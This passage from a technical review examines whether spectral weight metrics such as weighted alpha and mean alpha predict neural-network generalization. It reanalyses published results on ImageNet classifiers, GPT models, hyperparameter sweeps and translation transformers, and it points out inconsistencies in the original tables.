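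The choice between WᵀW and WᵀW/N has the same kind of effect. Dividing by N subtracts α log N from the layer's term, which is 9 when α = 3 and N = 1,000. Martin and Mahoney's 2019 paper divides by N. The later paper by Martin and colleagues gives both definitions, but its methods section describes using the weights without further normalization, except for multiplying the slices of k × k filters by k/√2 to put them on the same scale as fully connected layers. For 3 × 3 filters, this adds 0.65α to each term, or about 2 when α = 3. The scores of the eight VGG networks in the 2019 paper range only from 0.81 to 1.84.

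Weighted alpha can also be negative. The 2019 paper gives −0.42 for ResNet34 and −1.74 for one version of ResNet152, and attributes such values to the way ResNets scale and normalize their weights, which can push λ_max below 1. The logarithm is then negative, so a larger exponent lowers the score and makes the network look better, even though a larger exponent is worse. With λ_max = 0.1, a layer with α = 2 contributes −2 and a layer with α = 5 contributes −5.

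### Rescaling two layers without changing the network

A change of units can at least apply to all networks alike. In a ReLU network, one can also rescale individual layers without changing the outputs, by multiplying a layer's weights and biases by any positive b and dividing the next layer's weights by b, as noted for norm products.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, use this to show that the norms, weighted alpha and the log α-norm of a layer can take arbitrarily large or small values without any change in the function. The exponent α is the exception among the measures they list. They add that averaging over the two layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is not true of every measure. In the invented network, multiplying layer 2 by 10 and dividing layer 3 by 10 has these effects:

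| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean alpha | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Average of log λ_max | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Weighted alpha | 3.64 | 2.30 |

The average log norm stays the same because one layer gains exactly what the other loses. Weighted alpha multiplies the gain and the loss by the layers' exponents, so its sum over layers changes by 2(α₂ − α₃) log b, which is zero only if the two exponents are equal. The log α-norm shifts by the same amount. The rescaling therefore changes weighted alpha even though it leaves the average exponent and the average log norm unchanged. With b = 1,000, weighted alpha would fall to −0.36, and larger factors would lower it without limit.

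Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect such measures to predict a layer's quality. That goes further than the theorem, which covers every choice of weights, including many that training would never produce. Networks trained with the same recipe may have a similar balance of scale between layers, in which case weighted alpha could still track their accuracy. The theorem does show that weighted alpha depends on more than the function a network has learned, so it is not purely a measure of that function's complexity.

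Batch normalization divides a layer's outputs by their spread, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive constant has almost no effect on the function, even if no other layer changes. This rescaling changes the average log norm too, and only mean alpha stays the same.

### Comparing different architectures

These problems matter most when networks differ in design. The 2019 paper contains several networks with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet but very different scores:

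| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 (version b) | 79.26 | −1.74 |
| DPN98 | 79.19 | 0.11 |
| SE-ResNeXt50 | 79.00 | 1.81 |
| VGG11 | 68.97 | 1.84 |

SE-ResNeXt50 and VGG11 have almost the same weighted alpha, although their accuracies differ by ten percentage points. Weighted alpha is therefore of little use for comparing the accuracy of models from different families.

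A score based only on the exponents would not depend on scale, but it would still be affected by differences between architectures. Martin and colleagues found that the exponent α in VGG networks rises from about 2 to about 5 through the convolutional layers, then falls to between 2 and 2.5 in the fully connected layers. In the deepest ResNet, α stays near 2 almost to the end, while in DenseNets it varies erratically and reaches about 8. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures with either power-law or norm-based measures.

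A score that includes scale can misrank models even when they share an architecture. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT2-small have the same design, but GPT2-small had more and better training data and writes far better text. Weighted alpha still ranks GPT2-small as worse, at 9.62 compared with 7.01, while mean alpha ranks the two models correctly. Martin and colleagues attribute the error to what they call scale collapse, in which the largest eigenvalue is unusually small in many of the older model's layers. They recommend looking at α and λ_max separately, layer by layer, when a model may have problems.

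Discarding scale altogether can also make a score less accurate. Wilson and colleagues propose a measure that depends only on the last layer's weights and a regularization parameter. At the parameter's optimal value, scale cancels, and the measure depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. That ratio is 1.67 for eigenvalues of 9 and 1, and also for 90 and 10. When they followed ResNet50 during training and reset the parameter at every epoch, the scale-free score tracked test error poorly. Holding the parameter fixed, which keeps the information about scale, gave correlations above 0.9. However, they set the fixed value from the epoch with the lowest test error, so this version requires test data.

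## Tests on published models

Most of the evidence for weighted alpha comes from networks that other people trained. In 2019, Martin and Mahoney computed it for 61 ImageNet classifiers whose weights and test accuracies were already public, so they didn't need the images or have to train any networks themselves. Nobody had tuned these networks to suit the measure. But the networks in a family often differ in size, design and training recipe at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a correlation with accuracy.

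### The 2019 study

The clearest result came from VGG, a family of plain convolutional networks with 11 to 19 layers. Each depth exists with and without batch normalization:

| Network | Accuracy without (%) | α̂ without | Accuracy with (%) | α̂ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 68.97 | 1.84 | 70.45 | 1.60 |
| VGG13 | 69.66 | 1.65 | 71.51 | 1.36 |
| VGG16 | 71.64 | 1.41 | 73.52 | 1.08 |
| VGG19 | 72.08 | 1.16 | 74.27 | 0.81 |

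Eight networks form 28 pairs, and in 27 of them the more accurate network has the lower weighted alpha. The exception is the pair of VGG13 with batch normalization and VGG16 without it, whose accuracies differ by only 0.13 points.

Depth could explain the trend down each column, since the deeper networks are more accurate, but not the differences across each row. At all four depths, batch normalization raises accuracy and lowers weighted alpha. However, it also makes the scale of the weights before it nearly irrelevant to the network's function, so the lower weighted alpha could reflect a change of scale instead of heavier tails.

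The 15 ResNets give a looser fit, with 96 of 105 pairs in the predicted order. A 12-layer network scores 0.74 and the standard ResNet18 scores 1.09 (lower is better), but the 12-layer network is less accurate, at 63.82% compared with 70.48%. ResNet34 also has a lower score than the more accurate ResNet50. But the networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers each come in two versions, and the more accurate version always has the lower score.

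Counting pairs in the same way for every family in the study gives:

| Family | Networks | Pairs in the predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 27 of 28 |
| ResNet | 15 | 96 of 105 |
| MobileNet, version 1 | 4 | 5 of 6 |
| MobileNet, version 2 | 4 | 6 of 6 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| DPN | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SE-ResNet | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| CondenseNet | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| ShuffleNet | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| SE-ResNeXt | 2 | 1 of 1 |
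| SqueezeNet | 2 | 0 of 1 |
| ResNeXt | 2 | 0 of 1 |
| FDMobileNet | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| MeNet | 7 | 8 of 21 |

In total, weighted alpha orders 155 of 186 pairs correctly, or 83%, but more than half of the pairs come from the ResNets. Five families have only two networks each, and weighted alpha orders three of those five pairs correctly, about as many as expected by chance.

Martin and Mahoney present ResNeXt, MeNet and FDMobileNet as counterexamples. They say that the other eight families outside VGG and ResNet contain a single outlier, DenseNet169. Their own figures show more misfits than that:

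- SqueezeNet is on the list of families that work, but the more accurate of its two networks (58.69% against 58.18%) has the higher weighted alpha, 2.55 against 1.56.
- The DenseNet that breaks the order is DenseNet161, not DenseNet169. It is the most accurate of the four but scores worse than two of the others.
- The three-quarter-width MobileNet is more accurate than the half-width one but scores slightly worse.

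The text also reverses two of the counterexamples. It says weighted alpha is larger for the less accurate ResNeXt and FDMobileNet models, as the theory predicts, but in the table it is larger for the more accurate ones.

### How well plain norms did

Martin and Mahoney had already found that the average log Frobenius norm follows accuracy in the VGG family, apart from the two VGG13 networks. The larger study that Martin and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2021 compares two norms with two measures that use the tail exponent. Each cell below gives R², followed by Kendall's τ with accuracy:

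| Family | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.88, −0.79 | 0.98, −0.93 | 0.92, −0.93 | 0.96, −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92, −1.0 | 0.90, −1.0 | 0.96, −1.0 | 0.90, −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81, −0.79 | 0.74, −0.79 | 0.89, −0.89 | 0.88, −0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93, −1.0 | 0.99, −1.0 | 0.98, −1.0 | 0.97, −1.0 |

(The published table counts six VGG networks, but the accompanying plot names eight, and a τ of −0.93 is not possible with six networks unless some are tied.)

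The log spectral norm, which contains no exponent, fits VGG and DenseNet best. In the small ResNet and DenseNet families, all four measures rank the networks perfectly, so the rankings cannot show which measure is better. Weighted alpha has a clear advantage only in ResNet-1K, a larger and more varied set of ResNets from a different collection. A linear fit of accuracy to weighted alpha is off by about 1.8 points in that set, compared with 2.4 for the Frobenius norm and 2.8 for the spectral norm.

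Martin and colleagues say that norms do "a reasonably good job" on well-trained models. Their evidence against norms comes from poorly trained models and from a few families, such as ShuffleNet, where the spectral norm has almost no relation to accuracy.

The DenseNet result also differs from the one in 2019, when DenseNet161 was out of order. The ranking is now perfect. The two papers normalize the weights differently, which may be enough to change the position of one network in a family of four.

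### The survey of 27 series

Martin and colleagues then extended the comparison to many more architectures and to smaller image collections. The preprint's supplement gives separate results for 27 series, each with one architecture trained on one data set. Martin and colleagues count 211 networks across the architectures and data sets they used.

The researchers chose the series in a way that favours the measures. They state that the published summary includes only architectures for which the measures are positively correlated with test error, the direction the theory predicts. They also removed two EfficientNets as outliers after looking at the plots, and left out the ResNeXt networks trained on CIFAR-100 because these showed no trend with the norms. MeNet and FDMobileNet, whose results contradicted the theory in 2019, are not among the 27 series. The survey can still compare measures with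 one another, but it can't show how often any of them would work on a new family of networks.

The summary contains impossible numbers. R² and Kendall's τ cannot exceed 1, but the preprint gives an average R² of 3.89 for weighted alpha and an average τ of 3.86. The *Nature Communications* version repeats both.

Judging by the individual results, the printed mean and standard deviation for weighted alpha's R² were probably calculated from a summary of the R² values instead of the values themselves. Statistical software often summarizes a column of numbers with eight figures: the count, mean, standard deviation, minimum, three quartiles and maximum. For weighted alpha's R² values, those eight figures, including the count of 27, have a mean of 3.89 and a standard deviation of 9.34, which match the printed values. The caption's "108" networks also appears to be a mistake, since the supplement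 gives 108 as the number of regressions (27 series times four measures).

Averaging the 27 individual results gives the following. Here τ is measured against test error, so a positive value is good.

| Average | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², all 27 series | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| τ, all 27 series | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
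| R², 13 ImageNet series | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| R², 14 other series | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Over the whole survey, weighted alpha and the Frobenius norm are practically tied. Weighted alpha does better on ImageNet, where it has the higher R² in 10 of 13 series, and the Frobenius norm does better on the smaller data sets. The largest gap is for ResNets trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, where the Frobenius norm has an R² of 0.94 and ranks the networks perfectly, while weighted alpha has an R² of 0.08 and a τ of −0.33.

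The near-perfect VGG result also did not hold in the survey's set of 12 VGG networks, where weighted alpha's R² is 0.27, compared with 0.75 for the log spectral norm. So even within one architecture, the strength of the correlation depends a good deal on which trained networks one examines.

### GPT, GPT2 and scale collapse

Measures of scale and shape can give conflicting results, most clearly for OpenAI's first GPT and the better-trained GPT2-small, which weighted alpha ranks in the wrong order. The table also includes the three larger GPT2 models that Martin and colleagues measured. Its last column divides weighted alpha by the log spectral norm, which gives an ordinary weighted average of the exponents.

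| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Weighted average of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 | 4.08 |
| GPT2-small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 | 3.79 |
| GPT2-medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 | 3.78 |
| GPT2-large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 | 3.85 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 | 3.73 |

GPT is the weakest of the five models, but it has the lowest norms and the lowest weighted alpha. If the table lists the models from worst to best, weighted alpha orders only five of the ten pairs correctly. The metric in the last column orders eight correctly, because it keeps the exponents but removes most of the effect of scale.

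The exponents of individual layers also suggest that GPT is the weaker model. In GPT, α is about 4 in one group of layers and rises with depth to 12 in another. In GPT2-small, α stays near 3.5 in one group and does not exceed about 6 in any layer. Mean alpha therefore ranks the two models correctly.

Martin and colleagues attribute GPT's low scores to scale collapse, which they define as a sharp change in the size of some layers' weights while the other layers barely change. In GPT, the small norms outweigh the large exponents, so weighted alpha is low.

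The second example is ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, before and after compression with a method called group regularization. Compression lowered its accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%. The original network, being more accurate, should have had smaller spectral norms and a lower mean alpha. Its mean alpha was lower, but its spectral norms were larger on average.

This is weaker evidence than the GPT comparison. The loss of accuracy is 43 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Two layers also had α far above 6 in the original network but not in the compressed one, which Martin and colleagues take to mean that compression improved those layers. Their account of the norms is also inconsistent. They define the collapse here as unexpectedly small norms in the compressed layers, but later say the compression method spuriously increased the norms of two layers.

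From these cases they conclude that weighted alpha is best for comparing good models with very good ones, and mean alpha for telling good models from bad ones. The GPT2 results fit this conclusion. From medium to xl, weighted alpha falls steadily, while mean alpha rises from 3.82 to 3.97 and then falls to 3.81.

Someone with an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance which comparison applies. Weighted alpha doesn't reveal the problem with GPT, so one has to compute mean alpha as well and treat a disagreement between the two as a reason to look at individual layers. The evidence for using mean alpha as a diagnostic also comes from very few comparisons, and a measure unrelated to quality would order any one pair of models correctly half the time.

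### The 2026 retest

In 2026, Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison for image classifiers in torchvision, the standard PyTorch library. They first used the weights from the 2021 study, then the newest weights available in May 2026. To keep the comparison fair, they computed the older measures with WeightWatcher 0.2.7, the version that Martin and his co-authors had used.

They divided the newer models into three groups. One consists of networks that use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, just before the last layer. Another consists of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The remaining group contains the other convolutional networks. The table gives Spearman's ρ with top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses:

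| Group | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log α-norm | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old VGG, ResNet and DenseNet weights | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| May 2026, other convolutional networks | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| May 2026, dropout networks | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.45 | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| May 2026, vision transformers | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

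The old result replicates. Weighted alpha's correlation with accuracy is −1.00 for both ResNet and DenseNet, and −0.98 for VGG. On the newer convolutional networks, the pooled correlation changes sign, so networks with worse scores tend to be more accurate. The norms' correlations also change sign, so the failure is not specific to fitting power laws.

The correlation between mean alpha and accuracy has the wrong sign in three of the four groups, including the old weights. It is +0.95 for the old VGG networks, so the more accurate networks have larger exponents on average. This may be because deeper VGG networks have more late convolutional layers with large exponents, as Martin and colleagues observed in 2021. Weighted alpha is lower in the more accurate VGG networks, most likely because their largest eigenvalues are smaller. The best-known success of weighted alpha therefore seems to come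 mainly from scale, which is consistent with the log spectral norm's R² of 0.98.

Wilson and colleagues separated the dropout networks and vision transformers because their own measure, a free energy computed from the last layer, did not work on them. That measure reaches −0.71 on the remaining convolutional networks but 0.00 on the dropout networks, where weighted alpha does better. The older measures therefore look worst on the convolutional networks, the group left after removing those on which the new measure failed.

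### Results within families

Pooling is also a harder test than the one Martin and his co-authors recommended, since they warned against comparing very different architectures. The results for the May 2026 weights within each family are less one-sided:

| Family | Log Frobenius norm | Weighted alpha | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| DenseNet | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
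| RegNet | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| ResNeXt | −0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| ShuffleNet | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Wide ResNet | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNet (dropout) | −0.83 | −0.81 | −0.95 |
| MNASNet (dropout) | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| MobileNet (dropout) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| VGG (dropout) | −0.90 | −0.93 | 0.14 |
| Swin (transformer) | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
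| ViT (transformer) | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Weighted alpha has the predicted sign in 10 of the 13 families, compared with 8 for the Frobenius norm and 4 for mean alpha. If each sign were a coin toss, 10 or more would match the prediction about once in 22 tries. The pooled correlation can still be positive because average scores and accuracies differ between families (Simpson's paradox).

These results only modestly support weighted alpha. Four of the ten negative correlations lie between −0.20 and −0.40, which means little in families of four or five networks. The −1.00 for Wide ResNet comes from two networks. The ResNets were once among the strongest examples, but their correlation has weakened from −1.00 to −0.20.

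### Why the correlation weakened

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights, which developers have finely tuned for accuracy, may have become "over-regularized in some sense", but they don't say which spectral feature would reveal this. In HT-SR, excessive regularization should appear as exponents below 2 or as rank collapse, so one could check for it directly. The EfficientNets pose a problem for this idea because they are also heavily optimized modern networks, yet weighted alpha still has a correlation of −0.81 with their accuracy.

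New training recipes are a more specific explanation. Torchvision has let users choose among different sets of weights for the same model since version 0.13, and PyTorch lists the old ResNet50 weights at 76.13% accuracy. The newer recipe in PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* trains for 600 passes through the data. It blends training images, softens the labels so that the network isn't pushed towards complete certainty, and keeps a running average of the weights.

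Several of these changes could alter a spectrum without a matching change in accuracy. Averaging the weights over many updates removes some of the noise that, in one theory, causes heavy tails. The recipe sets weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to 0.00002. Changing this penalty can change the scale of the weights, which has little effect on the output in networks with batch normalization. If a library updates only some models in a family, a ranking within that family mixes the effects of recipe and depth. Comparing the old and new weights of ResNet50 would isolate the effect of the recipe, because the architecture stays the same.

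Some of the change may not come from training. The DenseNet correlation weakens from −1.00 with the old weights to −0.40 with the newer ones, but the scores that Martin and Mahoney published for the four DenseNets in 2019 already give exactly −0.40. A different normalization could therefore produce the whole difference without any change in the weights.

VGG shows a similar pattern. The correlations for the two norms and the free energy match to two decimal places between Wilson and colleagues' two tests, as expected if the weights were the same, but mean alpha's correlation drops from 0.95 to 0.14. This suggests that the fitting differed somehow, although both tests supposedly used the same software version.

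Model size could explain both the old successes and some of the new failures. In the older families, deeper networks were more accurate, so any score that fell with depth would have ranked them well. Larger networks are usually more accurate in ConvNeXt and Swin too, but in those families weighted alpha rises with accuracy. If weighted alpha rises with size in some designs and falls with it in others, it could correlate strongly with accuracy, positively or negatively, without measuring generalization.

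The best evidence against this explanation comes from the seven comparisons at equal depth in the 2019 study, four in VGG and three in ResNet. In all seven, the more accurate network has the lower weighted alpha. These comparisons are not independent, however, because the four VGG pairs all test the addition of batch normalization, and the three ResNet pairs all compare the same two versions of the design. None of the three studies adjusts its correlations for the number of parameters.

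## Tests on models trained with varied settings

Researchers who train the networks themselves can separate the effects of settings that vary together in published model families. In a sweep, they choose several values for settings such as depth, learning rate and batch size, and train a network for every combination. They can then compare networks that differ in only one setting. A score that depends only on depth, and falls as networks get deeper, can rank a published family correctly when the deeper networks are more accurate, but it can't rank networks of equal depth.

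Sweeps also include mediocre and poor networks, which developers rarely publish. However, the networks are usually small, and some combine settings in ways no engineer would choose. Varying several settings also helps, because a relation that holds across many kinds of change is harder to explain as separate effects of one setting. In Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment, for example, small batches could have caused the heavier tails and the better accuracy separately.

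### Norm-based measures on 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Three values for each of these seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set, the house numbers of SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped each run at the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise predict much of the generalization gap. Nearly all the networks had over 99% training accuracy, so the gap was almost the same as the test error.

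They scored more than 40 measures in two ways. The first is Kendall's τ over all the networks at once. The second controls for the settings. To test a measure on batch size, for example, they sorted the networks into 729 groups of three that differed only in batch size, computed τ within each group and averaged the results. They did the same for the other six settings and averaged the seven values. The depth-only measure described earlier would score 0.36 by the first method and 0.11 by the second.

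The table shows some of the results. The correlations are with the gap, so a good measure is positive.

| Measure | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width | All networks | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
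| Norm of all the weights | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The path norm sums the products of squared weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures the smallest change to the weights that pushes the training error above 10%, with larger weights allowed larger changes, and computing it requires training data. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of about two percentage points added would score 0.71 over all networks and 0.49 on the average.

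The spectral-norm bound's correlation with the generalization gap has the wrong sign for all seven settings. On depth, the bound does no better than a parameter count, because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this sweep while the bound grew with each layer. Dropout is more informative because it doesn't change the network's size. More dropout usually narrows the gap, but here it also came with larger norms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropout may have partly caused the norms to grow, in which case a larger norm can be a by-product of successful regularization.

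### Averages and worst cases

A theory's average performance across settings can hide a complete failure in some of them. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argues that a theory of generalization should be judged by the conditions in which it does worst. A theory that correctly predicts the effect of more data but gets the effect of depth backwards has not explained why networks generalize, even if its average performance is good.

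They illustrate the danger of relying on correlation with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The length of its weight vector gives a bound on its error, and this bound can be accurate. But doubling the vector after training changes the bound without changing any predictions. The length reflects how the data and the training rule interacted, and it stops being informative once that interaction is disturbed. Weighted alpha has the same weakness, because rescaling can change it without changing the network's function.

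For their own test, Dziugaite and colleagues varied width, depth, learning rate, training-set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They defined an environment as a pair of configurations that differ in only one of these, such as depth 3 and depth 4. They trained each configuration from ten random starts, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. A measure's sign-error is the share of pairs that it wrongly ranks by generalization gap, with each pair weighted by the difference between its two networks' gaps. They discarded environments in which the differences were too small to distinguish from noise, and compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs.

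Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time. The results differed by setting:

- Most measures correctly predicted the benefit of more training data. The product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found similar behaviour in norm-based bounds.
- Many measures failed in most of the depth environments. One of the better ones, based on sharpness, worked for a change from 3 to 4 layers but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
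- Width barely affected generalization, and only 328 of 4,000 width environments passed the noise filter. Even there, every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

The worst case is a severe standard because one unusual environment is enough for a measure to fail. All 24 measures fail it equally, so it can't identify the better ones. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the error that each measure stays below in 90% of environments, and they examine each setting separately. Separate results are more useful because a measure may be reliable for choosing a learning rate even if it is useless for choosing a depth.

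Neither study included the tail exponent. Their results therefore bear on only one of the two factors in weighted alpha, the largest eigenvalue.

### Simpson's paradox in the contest networks

Martin and Mahoney tested both factors on the networks mentioned earlier from a 2020 contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. There were 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10, and 54 of another convolutional design, trained on SVHN. The organizers had trained them in ten groups, each made up of networks of the same depth. They varied dropout within every group, batch size within all but one and weight decay within five. The CIFAR-10 groups also varied in width.

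The table gives Kendall's τ with test accuracy for each group. The predicted sign is now negative.

| Group | Layers | Mean alpha | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0xx | 4 | −0.55 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 1xx | 5 | −0.48 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2xx | 5 | −0.52 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 5xx | 8 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 6xx | 8 | −0.32 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
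| CIFAR-10, 7xx | 9 | −0.51 | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 average | | −0.41 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| SVHN, 6xx | 7 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| SVHN, 9xx | 10 | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| SVHN, 10xx | 10 | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| SVHN, 2xx | 13 | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.75 |
| SVHN average | | −0.63 | 0.36 | −0.53 |

The correlation for mean α has the predicted sign in all ten groups, while the correlation for the log spectral norm has the wrong sign in all ten. The result for α is some of the best evidence for the exponent, because neither depth nor the number of layers in the average can explain it. However, the groups vary largely the same settings, so they are not independent tests. If dropout raises accuracy and separately lowers α, it will do so in group after group. Martin and Mahoney did not compute the correlations with dropout held fixed.

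When they pooled the SVHN groups, both trends reversed: mean alpha rose with accuracy and the log spectral norm fell. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. An invented example shows how it happens:

| Network | Layers | Mean alpha | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3.0 | 84 |
| B | 7 | 3.4 | 82 |
| C | 13 | 4.0 | 94 |
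| D | 13 | 4.4 | 92 |

At each depth, the network with the lower exponent is more accurate. But the deeper networks have both larger exponents and better accuracy, so a line through all four points shows accuracy rising with the exponent.

The trend within groups helps with choosing a dropout rate once the depth is fixed, and the trend between groups with choosing the depth itself. Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale metrics capture large changes in architecture and shape metrics capture changes in training settings. They add that a single aggregate score, such as the one the contest used, would have hidden this difference.

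Both tasks support the part of the conclusion about training settings, but the part about architecture depends on the SVHN networks, which have only three different depths. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the log spectral norm rose with accuracy, which is the wrong direction, both within each depth and when the depths were pooled.

The paradox may also explain why these results conflict with those from the published image classifiers. Within those families, where depth often varies, mean alpha usually had the wrong sign, as it did in the pooled SVHN networks. A sweep at fixed depth can therefore favour one measure and a comparison across depths another.

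### Whether weighted alpha repairs the paradox

Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha corrects the problem because each factor makes up for the other's weakness. This seems to work on SVHN, where weighted alpha averages −0.53 within groups and its trend keeps the predicted direction when the groups are pooled.

On CIFAR-10, weighted alpha does not predict accuracy. Its average τ of 0.11 over the six groups has the wrong sign, mostly because one group has a τ of 0.70. In the other five groups, τ lies between −0.06 and 0.10, so weighted alpha has almost no relation to accuracy. Mean alpha alone has an average τ of −0.41 over all six.

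Weighted alpha multiplies an exponent by a norm. One falls as accuracy increases and the other rises, so the result depends on which varies more among the networks. The exponent dominates on SVHN. In most of the CIFAR-10 groups the two roughly cancel, and in the group with 0.70 the norm dominates. The formula does not ensure that the exponent will dominate. One would have to know the accuracies to tell which case applies, but the measure is meant to be used without them.

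Martin and Mahoney suggest that overtraining may explain the difference between the tasks, because in most of the CIFAR-10 groups, the networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. Even if overtraining explains the weak results, weighted alpha does not indicate that the networks are overtrained.

Other measures also did well on SVHN. The log Frobenius norm, a scale metric, averaged −0.57, slightly better than weighted alpha. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of the power-law fit averaged −0.66, slightly better than mean alpha. On CIFAR-10 the two measures averaged 0.07 and −0.22, respectively. Mean alpha was the most consistent of the six measures across the two tasks.

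### Translation networks and the sign of the norms

*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, by Yang and colleagues, moved the comparison from images to language, where training error usually stays well above zero and the gap can differ a great deal from the test error. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying four settings:

- the number of training sentence pairs, from 160,000 to 2.56 million;
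- the learning rate, with eight values;
- the width, from 256 to 1,024;
- the depth, from 4 to 8 layers.

The researchers varied width and depth in two separate grids of 200 networks each, with 40 networks appearing in both. They measured quality by the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with human ones. They tested 28 measures.

As predicted, the shape metrics tended to fall as translation improved. Most scale metrics rose, although they tracked the generalization gap well. This happened because a network can have a wider gap and still be better. Suppose one network has 40% training error and 42% test error, while another has 20% and 30%. The second has five times the gap but makes fewer mistakes on new text. If its weights are also larger, a norm will correctly indicate the wider gap and so rank the better network as worse.

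This happened within single training runs, where Yang and colleagues tracked all 360 networks and correlated each measure with BLEU over time. A measure that grows steadily during training will correlate with a widening gap, and also with translation quality while the translations are still improving.

Reversing the sign of the norms would not solve the problem, because their correlation with test performance is positive in some sweeps and negative in others. Yang and colleagues also argue that a theory that predicts the wrong direction is incomplete even when the correlation is strong. When the amount of data varied, scale metrics performed much better, and about as well as the shape metrics, after the researchers divided them by the square root of the number of training examples, as generalization bounds do. Part of their failure in that setting therefore came from leaving out the sample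 size.

### Which shape metrics worked

Yang and colleagues fitted three curves to each spectrum: a power law, a truncated power law and an exponential. The decay rate of the exponential had the highest median correlation with BLEU during training, followed by the truncation coefficient. This supports using the shape of the spectrum but not the idea of a power law, since an exponential does not have a heavy tail. Any measure of how quickly the large eigenvalues thin out may correlate with BLEU.

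Shape metrics did particularly well when only the learning rate or only the amount of data varied, and several ranked the networks almost perfectly when it was the amount of data. The sweep could not test the metrics on depth, because BLEU was nearly the same with four layers as with eight.

The sweep also produced a Simpson's paradox when Yang and colleagues added networks trained with very high learning rates, as the pooled trend ran opposite to the trend within groups. They say that HT-SR is meant for well-tuned networks and that one often has to keep poorly trained ones from biasing the results. Among the best-tuned networks for each amount of data, those with heavier tails did translate better. But this comparison has only five points, one for each amount of data, and the correlation could arise just because tail heaviness and translation quality both change steadily with the amount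 of data. Identifying the well-tuned networks also required their BLEU scores.

The 51 published language models, which include BERT, GPT2 and T5, gave weaker results. Across eight series, shape metrics did better on average than scale metrics, and hybrids such as weighted alpha fell in between. No metric had a particularly strong correlation. The test also assumed that the larger or deeper model in a series was better instead of measuring performance. It therefore shows which metrics fall as models grow, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of quality, which the sweep was meant to do.

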